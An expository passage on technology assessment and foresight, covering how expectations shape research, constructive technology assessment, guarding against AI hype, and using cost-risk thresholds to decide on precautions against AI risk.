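Audits examine existing systems. *Technology assessment* studies a technology's possible effects early enough to influence decisions about it, so it has to deal with expectations directly. Harro van Lente identifies three things that expectations do, each with a lesson for foresight, the formal study of possible futures.

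Expectations justify spending, so someone will use a foresight report to ask for money. The report should therefore include who commissioned it and what would prove it wrong. Expectations also guide where researchers look, so a foresight exercise should list the options that people have stopped considering. Finally, expectations coordinate people. A workshop that brings 30 companies to a shared vision may help them work together, but their agreement afterwards doesn't count as 30 independent forecasts.

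Arie Rip and other Dutch researchers developed *constructive technology assessment* from the 1980s onward. It brings together developers, users, regulators and critics while a technology's design can still change. For example, nurses and developers might work through what happens when an AI agent orders the wrong drug at night, and then decide who must approve its orders. The approach responds to a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980, that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. The evidence for it consists mostly of case studies, which can't show what the developers would have done without it. A company can also undermine it by sending junior staff to the workshops and making the important decisions elsewhere.

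The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans governed it, and it set out policy options without recommending one. This made it hard for one party to control, but it didn't stop Congress from closing the office by ending its funding.

Research bodies can also reduce exaggeration in the papers that assessments rely on. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as claims about a system's performance or abilities that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. A conference could turn that definition into a checklist. Authors would have to report their uncertainty, test a system outside the setting they built it in, and write that a model scored well on a multiple-choice test instead of saying it understands language. The wording requirement would also apply to a paper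 that says a model is "scheming".

Press releases also need checking for exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues (2014) examined 462 releases about health research from leading British universities and found exaggerated advice in 40 percent of them. When a release contained exaggerated advice, 58 percent of the news stories about it did too, compared with 17 percent when it did not.

A checklist like this works for claims about what a system does now, but it would be too strict for forecasts, because no experiment can yet confirm what AI will do in 2030. Thais treats the expectation of human-level AI in the near future as unscientific, but AI has since advanced faster than many sceptics expected. A better rule for forecasts is to require a date, a probability and a clear test.

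### Deciding with a discounted estimate

An official who has applied these methods may still not know whether the risk is 25 percent or 5 percent, but the difference doesn't always affect the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1 percent. Discounting an estimate matters only if it moves the estimate below that threshold, so a discount from 25 to 5 percent leaves the decision unchanged, while one from 2 to 0.5 percent reverses it.

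If the precaution worked only half the time, the threshold would be 2 percent. The threshold also depends on what people give up. Suppose a delay costs 1 to run and forgoes benefits worth 9, such as earlier access to medicines. The total cost is then 10 and the threshold is 10 percent, so cutting the estimate from 25 to 5 percent now reverses the decision. A delay might also let a less careful developer take the lead, which would reduce the loss it prevents.

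Opponents of a precaution can gain by exaggerating its cost, just as supporters can by exaggerating the danger. A chipmaker's estimate of what a slowdown would cost therefore needs the same checks as a safety organisation's estimate of the risk.

Thresholds can also show where opponents already agree. In the forecasting project, the sceptics' final risk estimate was 0.12 percent and the concerned group's was 20 percent. If both groups valued the loss at 100 units and expected a precaution to prevent all of it, both should accept a precaution that costs less than 0.12 units and reject one that costs more than 20. They would disagree only about precautions with costs between those amounts. A shared register of AI incidents might be cheap enough for both groups, while a worldwide halt to training might be too expensive for either.

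The same arithmetic shows when more research is worth paying for. Suppose an official thinks the risk is equally likely to be 25 or 5 percent, and a study could settle which. The study is worthless for deciding on the precaution that costs 1, because the official would take that precaution either way. It is worth up to 2.5 for deciding on the delay that costs 10. Without the study, the official would choose the delay, at a cost of 10. After the study, the official would choose the delay only if the risk was 25 percent and would accept an expected loss of 5 if it was 5 percent, for an average of 7.5.
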